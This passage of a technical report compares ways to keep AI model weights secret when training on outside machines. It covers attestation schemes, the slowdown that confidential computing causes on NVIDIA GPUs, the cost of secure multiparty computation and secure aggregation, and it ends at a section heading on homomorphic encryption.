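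Tamper-resistant enclosures are meant to protect a machine from its owner. Hardware security modules, small devices that store cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations, already use anti-tamper mechanisms. A reader commenting on Schneier's article argues that whole systems would need similar protection to withstand physical threats. A training server's enclosure would have to let out network traffic and the heat from power-hungry chips. As of 2024, RAND knew of no tamperproof device of this kind.

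The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that would regenerate their signing key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy these irregularities. The Ritual essay describes a four-year programme for the signing device alone, and says a complete processor still needed a feasibility study.

| Reply | What it establishes | Status | Whom the developer must trust |
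|---|---|---|---|
| POE | an organisation vouches for an Intel server | tools released | the organisation that signs |
| DCEA | the server and its host software match a data centre's TPM | prototype | the data-centre operator |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | inspectors found the chip with a named provider | early use | the inspectors and the provider |
| TEE Anchor | an organisation vouches for a chip | prototype | the organisation that signs |
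| List of approved chips | the report carries an approved chip's identity | in use on some networks | whoever holds the chips |
| Tamper-resistant server | the owner can't extract secrets from it | research | the manufacturer |

Every reply except the sealed server requires the developer to trust an operator again. A custody proof can identify that operator, which helps when the server belongs to a known company. It can't make an anonymous contributor trustworthy, because a contributor's signature on their own machine proves only that they have the machine.

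The networks that relied on TEEs seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could run a node or began to. Secret lets nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Azure signs a statement that the machine is in its cloud. Other nodes need manual approval or a vote.

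### The case for guarded data centres

Physical attacks are much harder in a large data centre. The Ritual essay says Google's have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. A thief would have to bring in the interposer, install it on the right live server and retrieve the data without anyone noticing. The essay calls such an attack "loud" because it would probably leave traces and involve several people, any of whom might report it.

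This is a good reason to distinguish a cloud company's building from a contributor's garage. It also makes confidential computing more valuable in the cloud, where it can stop an administrator who controls the software but has no physical access to the machine. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, argues in a passage quoted by the essay that the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. Glaze thinks removing the host from the trust boundary altogether is a bad aim.

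Rezabek and colleagues add an economic argument. They treat the data-centre company as a neutral third party, because customers would leave if they discovered that it had attacked its own machines. Suppose a theft is worth G to the company, discovery would cost it L, and the chance of discovery is c. Reputation deters the theft only if

c × L > G

For a large cloud company, L may be many billions of dollars. A small hosting firm might be worth less than the model on its servers, so the same argument gives a developer much less reassurance. The formula also covers only the company's incentives, not those of a technician who accepts a bribe. The attack becomes cheap again if that technician can spend 15 minutes alone with a server.

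Governments have methods that are harder to detect than an interposer. A government might order a cloud company to change the software around a TEE, or a chip maker to surrender secret keys, and forbid either company to tell the developer. The Ritual essay calls the surrender of keys speculative, because this would require Intel and AMD to keep the root keys for the processors they sell. A developer aiming for SL5 would still have to consider it, and could not detect it through guards or a valid custody proof.

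## How much confidential computing slows training

Guards and locked doors make confidential computing harder to attack, but its encryption slows training wherever the machines are. In some tests it made training steps 11% longer, and in others more than 40 times as long. Most of this gap comes from how researchers ran the tests. The group with the highest figures had to imitate NVIDIA's encryption with its own software, and in its slowest cases the GPUs did very little arithmetic between exchanges of data.

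### Where the time goes

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested an NVIDIA B300 with the mode on and off. With it on, large matrix multiplications reached 99.8% of their normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.1% longer. The GPU blocks outsiders from its main memory instead of encrypting the contents, so it has nothing to decrypt before it multiplies. The delays come from passing data or commands between chips.

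In confidential mode, the GPU can't copy data straight out of the host processor's memory, so the data passes through the bounce buffer in encrypted form. On the B300, this cut the transfer speed from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 GB/s on a B200 and traced the limit to the host processor, where a single core encrypts the data for each GPU at a rate of at most about 14 GB/s. Using more threads didn't help, but Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 GB/s by splitting the transfer among many separate processes, so better software could recover much of the speed.

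Small transfers are especially slow because each one takes a fixed time to set up. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.6 GB/s with 64 MB pieces but only 0.13 GB/s with 4 KB pieces. Ordinarily the program can start a copy and prepare the next piece of work while it runs, but Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same instruction makes the program wait until the copy has finished.

Training on a single server doesn't use this route much, because the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages can all stay on the GPUs. The input text adds little traffic, since a million tokens at four bytes each take up only 4 MB. The route matters much more when gradients have to leave the server.

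The host processor also has to launch the GPU's kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A training step can need thousands of launches, and in confidential mode each one passes through an encrypted command channel. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured 26 microseconds per launch on B300s, compared with 7.4 without protection. On the older H200s, protection only doubled the time. Asad and Grunseid found that protection added about 12 microseconds per launch on a single B200, and that launches took longer when eight GPUs worked together.

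This delay slows training when kernels are short, because the GPU finishes its work before the next launch arrives and has to wait. During a long multiplication, the host has time to send the next few launches, so the GPU can continue without waiting. Engineers can avoid most of the launches by recording a fixed sequence of kernels, called a CUDA graph, and starting it with one command. Asad and Grunseid tried this in a synthetic test that imitated a language model generating text, with about 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long with separate launches, but only 1.04 times as long with a graph.

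GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, which is far faster than the route through the host. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between B300s in confidential mode. Encryption reduces the bandwidth somewhat. Asad and Grunseid timed an all-reduce, in which GPUs add up their gradients or partial results and each receives the total. Its speed on four B200s fell from 185 GB/s to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although their table lists the loss as 10%.

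Each exchange also has a fixed delay, which Verma and Drean put at 10 to 15 microseconds on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s. They attribute it to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Encryption can't be the main cause, because H200s have a similar delay and don't encrypt NVLink traffic. The delay hardly matters in an exchange that takes a second, but it can add up with tensor parallelism, where a step can contain many short exchanges.

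Confidential mode also takes away a shortcut. The chips that connect the GPUs, called NVSwitches, can normally do the additions in an all-reduce themselves. Each GPU sends its numbers once and gets the total back. Without this help, the GPUs usually pass pieces around a ring and do the adding themselves. If n GPUs each hold S bytes, each one has to send

2 × (n − 1) / n × S

bytes. With eight GPUs that comes to 1.75 × S, instead of S. On Blackwell, the switch sees only encrypted numbers, which it can't add. Verma and Drean say that Hopper keeps the shortcut because its confidential mode trusts the switch. However, NVIDIA (2025), in its operations guide, lists the multicast functions that the shortcut relies on as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two generations this explains.

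### What three groups measured

Before the two studies from 2026, the most detailed test of training on several protected GPUs was Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. The three groups report their results differently. Some figures give the extra time per step, and others give the loss of throughput, meaning how much less training the machine gets through per hour. If throughput falls by a fraction f, each step takes

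1 / (1 − f)

times as long. An 18% loss of throughput therefore makes each step 22% longer. The table puts all the results in this form, with an unprotected step counting as 1.

| Study | Hardware | Training job | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | average over six models | 8.68 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 |
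| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 1.24 |
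| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 1.11 |

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California used data parallelism. NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own programs to encrypt and check every message between GPUs. These programs ran on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits.

On one H100, training times under the emulation and under NVIDIA's real confidential mode agreed to within 1.3% on average for the language models and 16% for the image models. With only one GPU, this comparison tested the link between the host processor and the GPU but not the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown in the main experiment.

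The size of that slowdown follows from the number of messages. In a ring of n GPUs, an all-reduce takes n − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to hand out the totals. In each round, every GPU has to encrypt and sign one message, then decrypt and check another. Lee and colleagues count this as 4 × (n − 1) operations. The training software split GPT-2-XL's gradient into 142 pieces, each with its own all-reduce, so four GPUs had to perform

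4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704

operations per step. The GPUs had little else to do, because memory limits restricted each one to a single training example at a time. With eight GPUs, a step took 81.8 times as long as normal.

The default settings send many small pieces so that the GPUs can exchange some gradients while still computing others. This makes sense when messages are cheap. Lee and colleagues raised the size of each piece from 44 MB to about 430 MB, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The steps then took 3.03 times as long as unprotected ones, down from 41.6. (The figure of 8.68 for all six models is presumably a geometric mean. Two of the models were above 41 and none was below 3, so an ordinary average would be at least 16.)

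On Blackwell GPUs, which have dedicated encryption circuits, an all-reduce loses only around a sixth of its speed. The figures from Lee and colleagues come from an emulation in which GPUs encrypt in software, so they are a poor estimate for current hardware. Even in that emulation, the slowdown depended heavily on how the GPUs divided the work. When two GPUs each stored part of GPT-2-XL and fetched the rest as needed (fully sharded data parallelism), training steps took only 21% longer.

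Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, fine-tuned two public models using NVIDIA's real confidential mode. They ran each job once with protection and once without, and took the median speed over roughly 80 to 100 steps. On both machines, protection slowed LoRA more than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which reduces the arithmetic in each step. But it still has to launch and coordinate many of the same operations, so the delays from confidential mode take up a larger share of the time. Pretraining updates all the weights, so the full fine-tuning figures of 1.22 and 1.27 are more relevant here.

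Asad and Grunseid got lower figures with two of their company's own models and Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. They summarize the slowdown as about 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 24% they measured with FP8, an 8-bit number format. They explain the higher figure by saying that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each training step, so exchanges between GPUs take up more of it. But without confidential computing, their FP8 step took 14.5 seconds and the 16-bit version took 13.95, although FP8 is supposed to be faster. This suggests that the FP8 job was poorly tuned, so the 24% may not apply to a well-tuned one.

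The two studies from 2026 also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with Verma and Drean's H200s, which lost 18% of their throughput with no encryption on those links. It doesn't fit easily with Asad and Grunseid's own numbers either. If encryption only made exchanges 16% slower, the exchanges would have to take up about 70% of an unprotected step to make the step 13% longer. The fixed delays and the launches probably contribute as well.

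Differences between the training jobs could explain much of the remaining gap between the results. Asad and Grunseid's 41B model took about 14 seconds per step, so its delays were spread over a lot of arithmetic. Verma and Drean's Llama recipe used SQuAD, a collection of short reading-comprehension passages, so its steps may have involved less arithmetic. The two groups also used different training software, and software can have a large effect. In Yin and Wang's tests of text generation, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the speed that one program had lost.

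Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, both sell confidential computing, so both benefit if the penalty looks small. Tinfoil nonetheless published the less favorable figures. Verma and Drean point out that NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" on Blackwell without publishing the measurements behind the claim. The academic study has no such conflict of interest, but it used emulated encryption. Until someone independent tests current hardware, a reasonable estimate is that each pretraining step on one eight-GPU server takes 10 to 30% longer. The developer would need proportionally more GPU-hours, which would reduce any savings from using outside machines.

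The penalty could also grow as GPUs get faster. Yin and Wang ran the same text-generation software on two Blackwell GPUs and found that confidential computing reduced its speed by about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 but about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished its arithmetic sooner, while the delays between chips stayed about the same.

### Training across many servers

All of these measurements come from single servers, but a frontier model needs many. Because confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, gradients bound for another server have to pass through the host processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes the usual protection for network traffic, which is encryption in software with a protocol such as TLS. A gradient therefore takes this route:

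1. The sending GPU encrypts the gradient and places it in the bounce buffer.
2. The confidential virtual machine decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the network.
3. The network card sends it to the other server.
4. The virtual machine there decrypts it, encrypts it for its own GPU and places it in another bounce buffer.
5. The receiving GPU fetches it and decrypts it.

The slowest part inside each server is likely to be the link between the host processor and the GPU, at about 10 GB/s per GPU. The 140 GB gradient of a 70B model takes 14 seconds to pass through one such link. In a fast cluster, each GPU can have a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, which would carry the same gradient in 2.8 seconds. Over a 1 gigabit per second internet line, the gradient takes almost 19 minutes.

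The effect on training depends on how much computing happens between exchanges. The table assumes that the GPUs stop computing during each exchange and that the whole gradient passes uncompressed through one link. For the internet cases, it adds the full 14 seconds to the transmission time.

| Setting | Computing between exchanges | Exchange without protection | Exchange with protection | Extra time |
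|---|---|---|---|---|
| cluster, 5-second steps | 5 s | 2.8 s | 14 s | 144% |
| cluster, 40-second steps | 40 s | 2.8 s | 14 s | 26% |
| internet, exchange every step | 40 s | 1,120 s | 1,134 s | 1.2% |
| internet, exchange every 500 steps | 20,000 s | 1,120 s | 1,134 s | 0.07% |

The cluster figures are rough. A server with eight GPUs has eight links to the host, and if the GPUs share the gradient evenly, the exchange takes 1.75 seconds instead of 14. Without confidential mode, the same server would need 0.35 seconds, so the exchange still takes five times as long with it. Real clusters also hide much of this time by exchanging some gradients while computing others. That overlap could reduce the penalty, but confidential mode interferes with it because the program has to wait for its copies to finish.

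For training over the internet, even the small figures in the table overstate the slowdown. The protected link is 80 times as fast as a 1 gigabit line, so the GPU can fetch each part of an update while the next part is still arriving. This would still mostly hold on faster lines. The sites in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo had links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which carry at most about 0.6 GB/s, while the protected link carries about 10 GB/s.

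Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates of about 2 GB. Each update would take 0.2 seconds to pass through one protected link. Even if a participant also had to load updates from 19 others, the total of 40 GB would take four seconds. The slowdown inside the server would add far more time. If it lengthened the 20 minutes of training by 11% to 27%, each round would take about 10% to 26% longer.

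Confidential computing should also add little delay to the exchanges in pipeline training over the internet. Orion-100B's compressed transfers were 2.2 MB each, which take about 18 milliseconds on a 1 gigabit line and around a third of a millisecond through the protected link. A contributor with one GPU would have no NVLink traffic to slow down. Kernel launches would then be the main source of slowdown, and engineers could remove many of them with CUDA graphs.

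Machines that join partway through a run have to load the model first. With standard software, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120B model onto protected GPUs. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opened several encrypted channels and reused them. Downloading the weights over a home connection would take far longer than either load. Attestation and starting the virtual machine also take time, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure them.

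There is little direct evidence for any of these estimates. Neither of the 2026 training studies tested more than one server, and Yin and Wang left the question for later work. Lee and colleagues predict that the host processor's encryption would become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but didn't test this. The closest measurement comes from *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025), in which three participants trained small image classifiers inside Intel TDX virtual machines for 100 rounds. TDX and network encryption each slowed communication in almost every case. The models had at most about 12 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about clusters of GPUs exchanging many gigabytes.

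Reinforcement learning has a different bottleneck, because contributors spend most of their time generating answers. After each token, the GPU sends the result back to the host processor, which uses it to schedule the next step. In confidential mode, the whole program waits for this tiny copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34 to 39% drop in throughput on an 8B model running on one B200 with standard software. They then moved the waiting to a separate thread so the main program could keep running. In tests of a 72B model with this and other fixes, the median throughput loss was 1.2%.

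Longer answers also reduce the slowdown. On eight B200s, a 229B mixture-of-experts model lost 14.4% of its throughput when it wrote 256 tokens per answer, but only 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Models that reason at length before answering would be near the lower figure. But Verma and Drean found much larger losses with software that lacked the fixes. When a server handled only one short request at a time, each token took more than twice as long. A network could avoid most of these losses by sending its contributors large batches of problems and up-to-date software.

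### Removing the bounce buffer

Chip makers are working on a way for the GPU to read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. This is called TEE-I/O, and the main standard for it is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). The virtual machine checks the identity of a device, such as a GPU or a network card, and accepts it into its trusted area. After that, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory. Circuits at each end of the PCIe connection encrypt the traffic, so processor cores don't have to.

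If the GPU and the network card both supported TDISP, the card could read gradients directly from GPU memory again. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove the detour through the host processor, which would help conventional clusters most. A developer could then train across many protected servers without the fivefold drop in transfer speed. The gradients would still need encryption on the network between servers.

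TDISP wouldn't remove every delay, because it covers only the PCIe connection and exchanges over NVLink would keep their fixed delays. Verma and Drean think NVIDIA can fix the slow kernel launches, but that the loss of arithmetic in the switches is harder to undo because it follows from the decision not to trust those chips. TDISP also wouldn't stop attacks on the host processor's memory, such as TEE.fail.

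Nertney and Mandakolathur say every part of the system has to support the new method, including the GPU, the host processor, the firmware, the driver and any PCIe switch between the two chips. The hardware was ready before the software. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, its version of TEE-I/O, and expected operating systems and devices to be ready "later in 2025".

That forecast was too optimistic. In March 2026, the developer Xu (2026) posted changes that would add part of TDX Connect to Linux. They covered only encryption of the connection, which has to be in place before a virtual machine can accept a device. Xu hoped to get them into Linux 7.1 but called this target "quite aggressive". In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support still wasn't shipping for their system. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware)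 reports that Intel is adding trusted I/O as it moves from SGX to TDX.

None of these sources gives a firm date for a complete system, so a developer planning to train on a protected cluster in 2027 shouldn't count on a complete system being ready by then. A developer using low-communication training has less reason to wait for one.

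## Training on secret-shared weights with multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) splits each weight into random-looking pieces held on machines with different owners, who train the model together without ever combining the pieces. Someone who attached an interposer to one of these machines would record meaningless numbers. Confidential computing, by contrast, puts readable weights on a contributor's machine and relies on the chip to hide them from its owner. But MPC requires the machines to exchange so much data that researchers have used it to train only small networks from scratch.

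### Adding and multiplying secrets

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random pieces, called shares, that add up to it. Suppose a weight is 7 and only the last two digits of any result count. The developer picks a random number, say 62, and gives it to party A. Party B gets 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which counts as 7. Either share alone is consistent with every possible weight.

To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares. A gets 43 and B gets 69, which sum to 112, or 12 modulo 100. This takes no communication, and neither does multiplying a secret by a number that everyone knows.

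Multiplying two secrets is harder because the product (62 + 45) × (81 + 24) contains the terms 62 × 24 and 45 × 81, and each party holds only one of the two numbers in each term. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A dealer prepares the triple in advance and gives each party a share of each number.

| | Value | A's share | B's share |
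|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 13 | 50 | 63 |
| b | 21 | 90 | 31 |
| c = ab | 73 | 15 | 58 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. It sends both results to the other party.
2. Both parties can now work out d = x − a = −6 and e = y − b = −16. These reveal nothing about x and y, because the parties don't know a or b.
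3. Since xy = (a + d)(b + e), the product equals c + db + ea + de. Each party computes this from its own shares of a, b and c, and only A adds de. A gets 71 and B gets 64, which make 135, or 35.

Real systems work modulo 2⁶⁴ and store fractions as scaled whole numbers. They also use triples of matrices, so the parties exchange two disguised matrices for each matrix multiplication instead of a message for every individual product. But each layer needs the previous layer's output, so the parties must communicate at every layer.

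Public weights would avoid much of this. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that each server can multiply its share of the data by a public weight matrix on its own. A closed model's weights are secret too, so the servers must exchange data for every matrix multiplication.

### Why comparisons and softmax cost more

The parties have to build everything else in a language model from sums and products. Even checking whether a number is negative takes many steps, because neither share shows the sign. The parties convert their shares into shares of the individual binary digits, then work out the carries to find the top digit, which gives the sign. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which describes a system for adapting language models under MPC, reports that this takes seven rounds and 3,456 bits of communication for a 64-bit number, compared with one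 round for a multiplication.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs several such operations in a row. The parties find the largest score through a knockout tournament of comparisons. They approximate each exponential eˣ as (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight successive squarings. Then they find the reciprocal of the total, s, by starting with a guess y and replacing it with y(2 − sy) ten times. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between other layers, need a reciprocal square root, and the Adam optimiser needs one for every weight it trains.

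*SecP-Tuning* reports that softmax took 75% of the time in fine-tuning a whole model on 512-token inputs. Ordinary training spends most of its time on matrix multiplication instead.

### Who has to be honest

Most MPC training systems assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the numbers they see. An anonymous contributor may not follow the protocol. If party A adds 1 to its share, the weight changes from 7 to 8 and B cannot tell. The proof of secrecy also no longer applies, because it covers only parties who follow the protocol. A protocol with malicious security withstands parties who cheat, usually by making them prove that each step was correct. *SecDVA* (2026) offers such protocols for softmax, normalisation and GELU, a common activation function. *SecP-Tuning* uses the semi-honest model because malicious security has significantly higher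 overhead.

Protocols also differ in how many parties can collude without breaking security. Some need an honest majority. In a common three-party design, each secret is split into three pieces and each party holds two, so any two parties can pool their pieces and read everything. Other protocols stay secure even with a dishonest majority, as long as one party refuses to collude. Simple additive sharing has this property because all the shares are needed to recover the secret, but the parties then have to create their triples without trusting anyone, which requires heavier cryptography.

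Using a dealer avoids that work but adds another party that could collude. In the example above, the dealer knows that a is 13 and party A knows that d is −6, so together they can work out that x is 7 without B's help.

The developer could prevent collusion by acting as one of the parties, but this would save it no computation, because each party has to multiply matrices as large as those in ordinary training at least twice for each product. Acting as the dealer would not save computation either, because computing c for a matrix triple takes the same multiplication that the developer wanted to outsource.

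The developer needs at least two outside owners who won't work together. MPC then protects the weights from an attacker who controls only one of them, whatever the attacker's budget. No current TEE can do this. But a criminal group could enrol machines under two names, and a state could break into two companies. The parties also have to know which operations to perform, so MPC doesn't hide the architecture or much of the training recipe.

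### What researchers have trained

In 2017, *SecureML*, by Mohassel and Zhang, described the first system for training neural networks this way. Its network had 266 neurons. Later systems ran on GPUs and used more efficient protocols. The last two rows of the table are fine-tuning jobs on RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights.

| System | Parties | Training job | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
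| SecureML | 2 | 3 layers, 60,000 examples | 5.8 hours |
| CryptGPU | 3 | AlexNet on 100,000 small images | about 10 days (projected) |
| Piranha | 3 | VGG16, 10 passes through the data | 33 hours |
| Orca | 2 and a dealer | small image classifier | 45 to 112 minutes |
| SecP-Tuning's baseline | 2 and a dealer | fine-tuning all weights | 65.9 hours |
| VeilTune | 2 and a dealer | fine-tuning a small adapter | 2.5 hours |

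Preparing triples and other random material took up most of SecureML's time. The training itself took 653 seconds on a local network. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, Keller and Sun (2021) later trained a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours.

*CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest comparison with ordinary training. It used three servers in the same Amazon region, with links of about 10 gigabits per second. One training step of AlexNet on 128 images took 11.3 seconds, about 1,100 times as long as the 0.0099 seconds it took on a single unprotected GPU. Because the protected run used three GPUs, it took about 3,400 times as much GPU time. The paper describes the slowdown for training as roughly 2,000-fold, but the times it reports for five combinations of model and dataset give slowdowns between 600-fold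 and 1,600-fold.

*Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) trained networks 16 to 48 times faster than the same protocols did on ordinary processors. Its 33-hour run for VGG16 was still about 475 times slower than ordinary training, which Watson and colleagues put at 250 seconds. Part of the speedup came from using approximations and from revealing some intermediate values during softmax. Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues report in *Orca* (2024) that the approximations lowered VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 67% to 55%.

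Orca, a system built by Jawalkar and colleagues, reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 45 minutes and 69% in 112 minutes. They say that a series of papers has cut secure training on CIFAR-10 from years to under an hour. But Orca took less than an hour partly because it trained models with thousands of weights instead of millions. When both systems trained the same large models, Orca was about 7.3 times as fast as Piranha.

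Orca also greatly reduces the traffic during training. The dealer gives each party a key for every comparison, which lets the parties compare numbers with very little communication. Each key works only once. A key for a basic comparison of 64-bit numbers takes up about 950 bytes, by Jawalkar and colleagues' formula, while the older method exchanges 432 bytes. They shrank the keys for several operations by up to five times, but reading them from disk was still a bottleneck. If the dealer had to send the keys over the internet, much of the traffic would move to an earlier stage instead of being removed.

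The closest anyone has come to training the kind of model a frontier developer would want to protect is fine-tuning a language model. *SecP-Tuning* measured 970 GB of traffic for one training step on 512-token inputs, with all of RoBERTa-large's weights secret. The paper reports that the step took 11 minutes at 3 gigabits per second, but sending 970 GB at that speed takes 43 minutes, so the traffic figure is probably safer to use. A whole fine-tuning job on short film reviews generated 67 TB of traffic.

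*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brought this down to 3.9 TB, with accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of ordinary training. The original model was public, and only a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) in the last eight of its 24 layers was kept secret. Each step took about a minute at 3 gigabits per second and 11 minutes at 200 megabits per second. An A100 should need less than a tenth of a second for the same step without the protection, so the slowdown is still at least several hundredfold. The 2.5-hour job trained the model to classify film reviews from 32 labelled sentences.

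Results for inference, such as Orca's classification of a full-size photograph in under a second, look much better but are a poor guide to training, which adds a backward pass and weight updates. Those two steps took 73% of the time in *SecP-Tuning*'s fully secret fine-tuning. In VeilTune, the backward pass needed only about a seventh of the forward pass's traffic, because the weights were public and each party could do much of the pass alone. Pretraining a closed model would be more like the fully secret fine-tuning, because its weights must stay secret.

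Adding more parties makes collusion harder, but the published systems for many parties are even more limited. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) reports training a model with 408 parameters among 12 parties in under half an hour. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 21 parties, but only for inference, and leaves protection against cheating to future work.

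### One step of a billion-weight model

Nobody appears to have trained a billion-weight language model from scratch under MPC, but the measurements from VeilTune allow a rough estimate of the traffic. Suppose the model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, which gives it about 1.2 billion weights. In each layer, GELU acts on 8,192 numbers per token. VeilTune's GELU used 15.3 GB for about 15.7 million numbers, or 970 bytes each, counting data sent and received. GELU alone would therefore need

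24 × 8,192 × 970 bytes ≈ 190 MB per token

The table assumes two contributors with 1 gigabit per second in each direction. The last row uses a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight.

| | Tokens | Traffic for GELU | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one passage | 2,048 | 390 GB | 26 minutes |
| one step with a typical batch | 500,000 | 95 TB | 4.4 days |
| full training run | 24 billion | 4.6 million TB | about 580 years |

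Softmax could easily double these figures, because with 16 attention heads each token would have about twice as many attention scores as GELU inputs. Replacing GELU with ReLU, which needs one comparison and one multiplication, might cut its share to a quarter.

Round-trip delays add up even on a very fast line. VeilTune needed 1,208 rounds of communication per training step for eight layers, not counting the weight update. At that rate, 24 layers would need about 3,600 rounds. If each round trip took 40 milliseconds, the parties would spend almost two and a half minutes per step just waiting.

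DiLoCo and similar methods can't remove this traffic, because they rely on each participant running hundreds of steps alone, and an MPC party can't finish even one layer alone. Compression doesn't help much either. Covenant-72B's participants sent only the largest numbers in each update, but an MPC party can't tell which numbers are large, and its shares look random, so they don't compress.

A developer could use low-communication training between groups, with each pair of contributors training a secret-shared copy of the model on different text. A thousand pairs might then finish the GELU traffic in seven months. A single ordinary server with eight modern GPUs could train the same model in about a day. More pairs also mean more chances for collusion, since every pair holds a complete copy between them. If 1% of contributors belong to the same ring and the developer pairs people at random,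 the chance that at least one pair belongs entirely to the ring is

1 − (1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Large batches also cause a problem with accuracy. After each multiplication, the parties have to drop surplus digits from their shares, and the method that uses less communication occasionally produces a wildly wrong number. Xie and colleagues detect the damaged steps and skip them without revealing which they were. They skipped about 10% of steps on the shortest texts and half on the longest, which implies roughly one failure for every 3,500 to 5,000 tokens. At that rate, a batch of 500,000 tokens would contain at least 100 failures, so every step would be skipped. An exact method exists, but it adds communication to every product.

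The claim that cryptography costs too much is therefore correct for pretraining with MPC. Training would run several hundred times slower and use two or three machines at once, which would cancel out any plausible discount on outside compute. Slower internet links would increase the slowdown. Fine-tuning a small secret adapter is more realistic, at least for a developer who cares more about secrecy than cost.

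### Protecting only part of the training

One way to speed up MPC is to let the parties see some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues tested how much this reveals in earlier fine-tuning systems, where the owner of the training data sees some of the model's internal or final outputs. The data owner could use the internal outputs for a single batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the secret adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of film-review tests. The data owner's model, trained without the attack, agreed on 90.6%. On a harder reasoning task, the attack raised agreement from 72.4% to 93%.

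Secure aggregation is far cheaper because it protects only the averaging of updates. Each contributor trains normally on readable weights, then hides its update with random masks that cancel out in the total. Take three contributors whose updates are 4, 7 and 1, again counting only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Contributor | Update | Masks | Sends |
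|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 30 + 55 | 89 |
| 2 | 7 | − 30 + 80 | 57 |
| 3 | 1 | − 55 − 80 | 66 |

The three messages add up to 212, which reduces to 12, the correct total. The server never sees an individual update. Apart from setting up the masks, each contributor sends about as much data as it would without them, and only once per exchange, so the method works well with DiLoCo.

Gradient inversion is harder when an attacker sees only the sum of many updates. This would help a developer who trained on customers' documents at several sites and didn't want the averaging server to recover the documents. But if all but one of the contributors collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover the remaining contributor's update.

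Secure aggregation does not keep the model secret from contributors. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that federated fine-tuning normally shares the model's parameters with participants, which many developers don't want. Its system secret-shares the parameters as well as the updates, which brings back the heavy communication of MPC.

Hiding individual updates also makes sabotage harder to catch, because a validator like Covenant-72B's can't test masked updates one by one. Masks would also interfere with Covenant-72B's compression, in which each participant chose which positions in its update to send. The masks cancel only if participants all send the same positions.

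## Training on encrypted weights with homomorphic encryption

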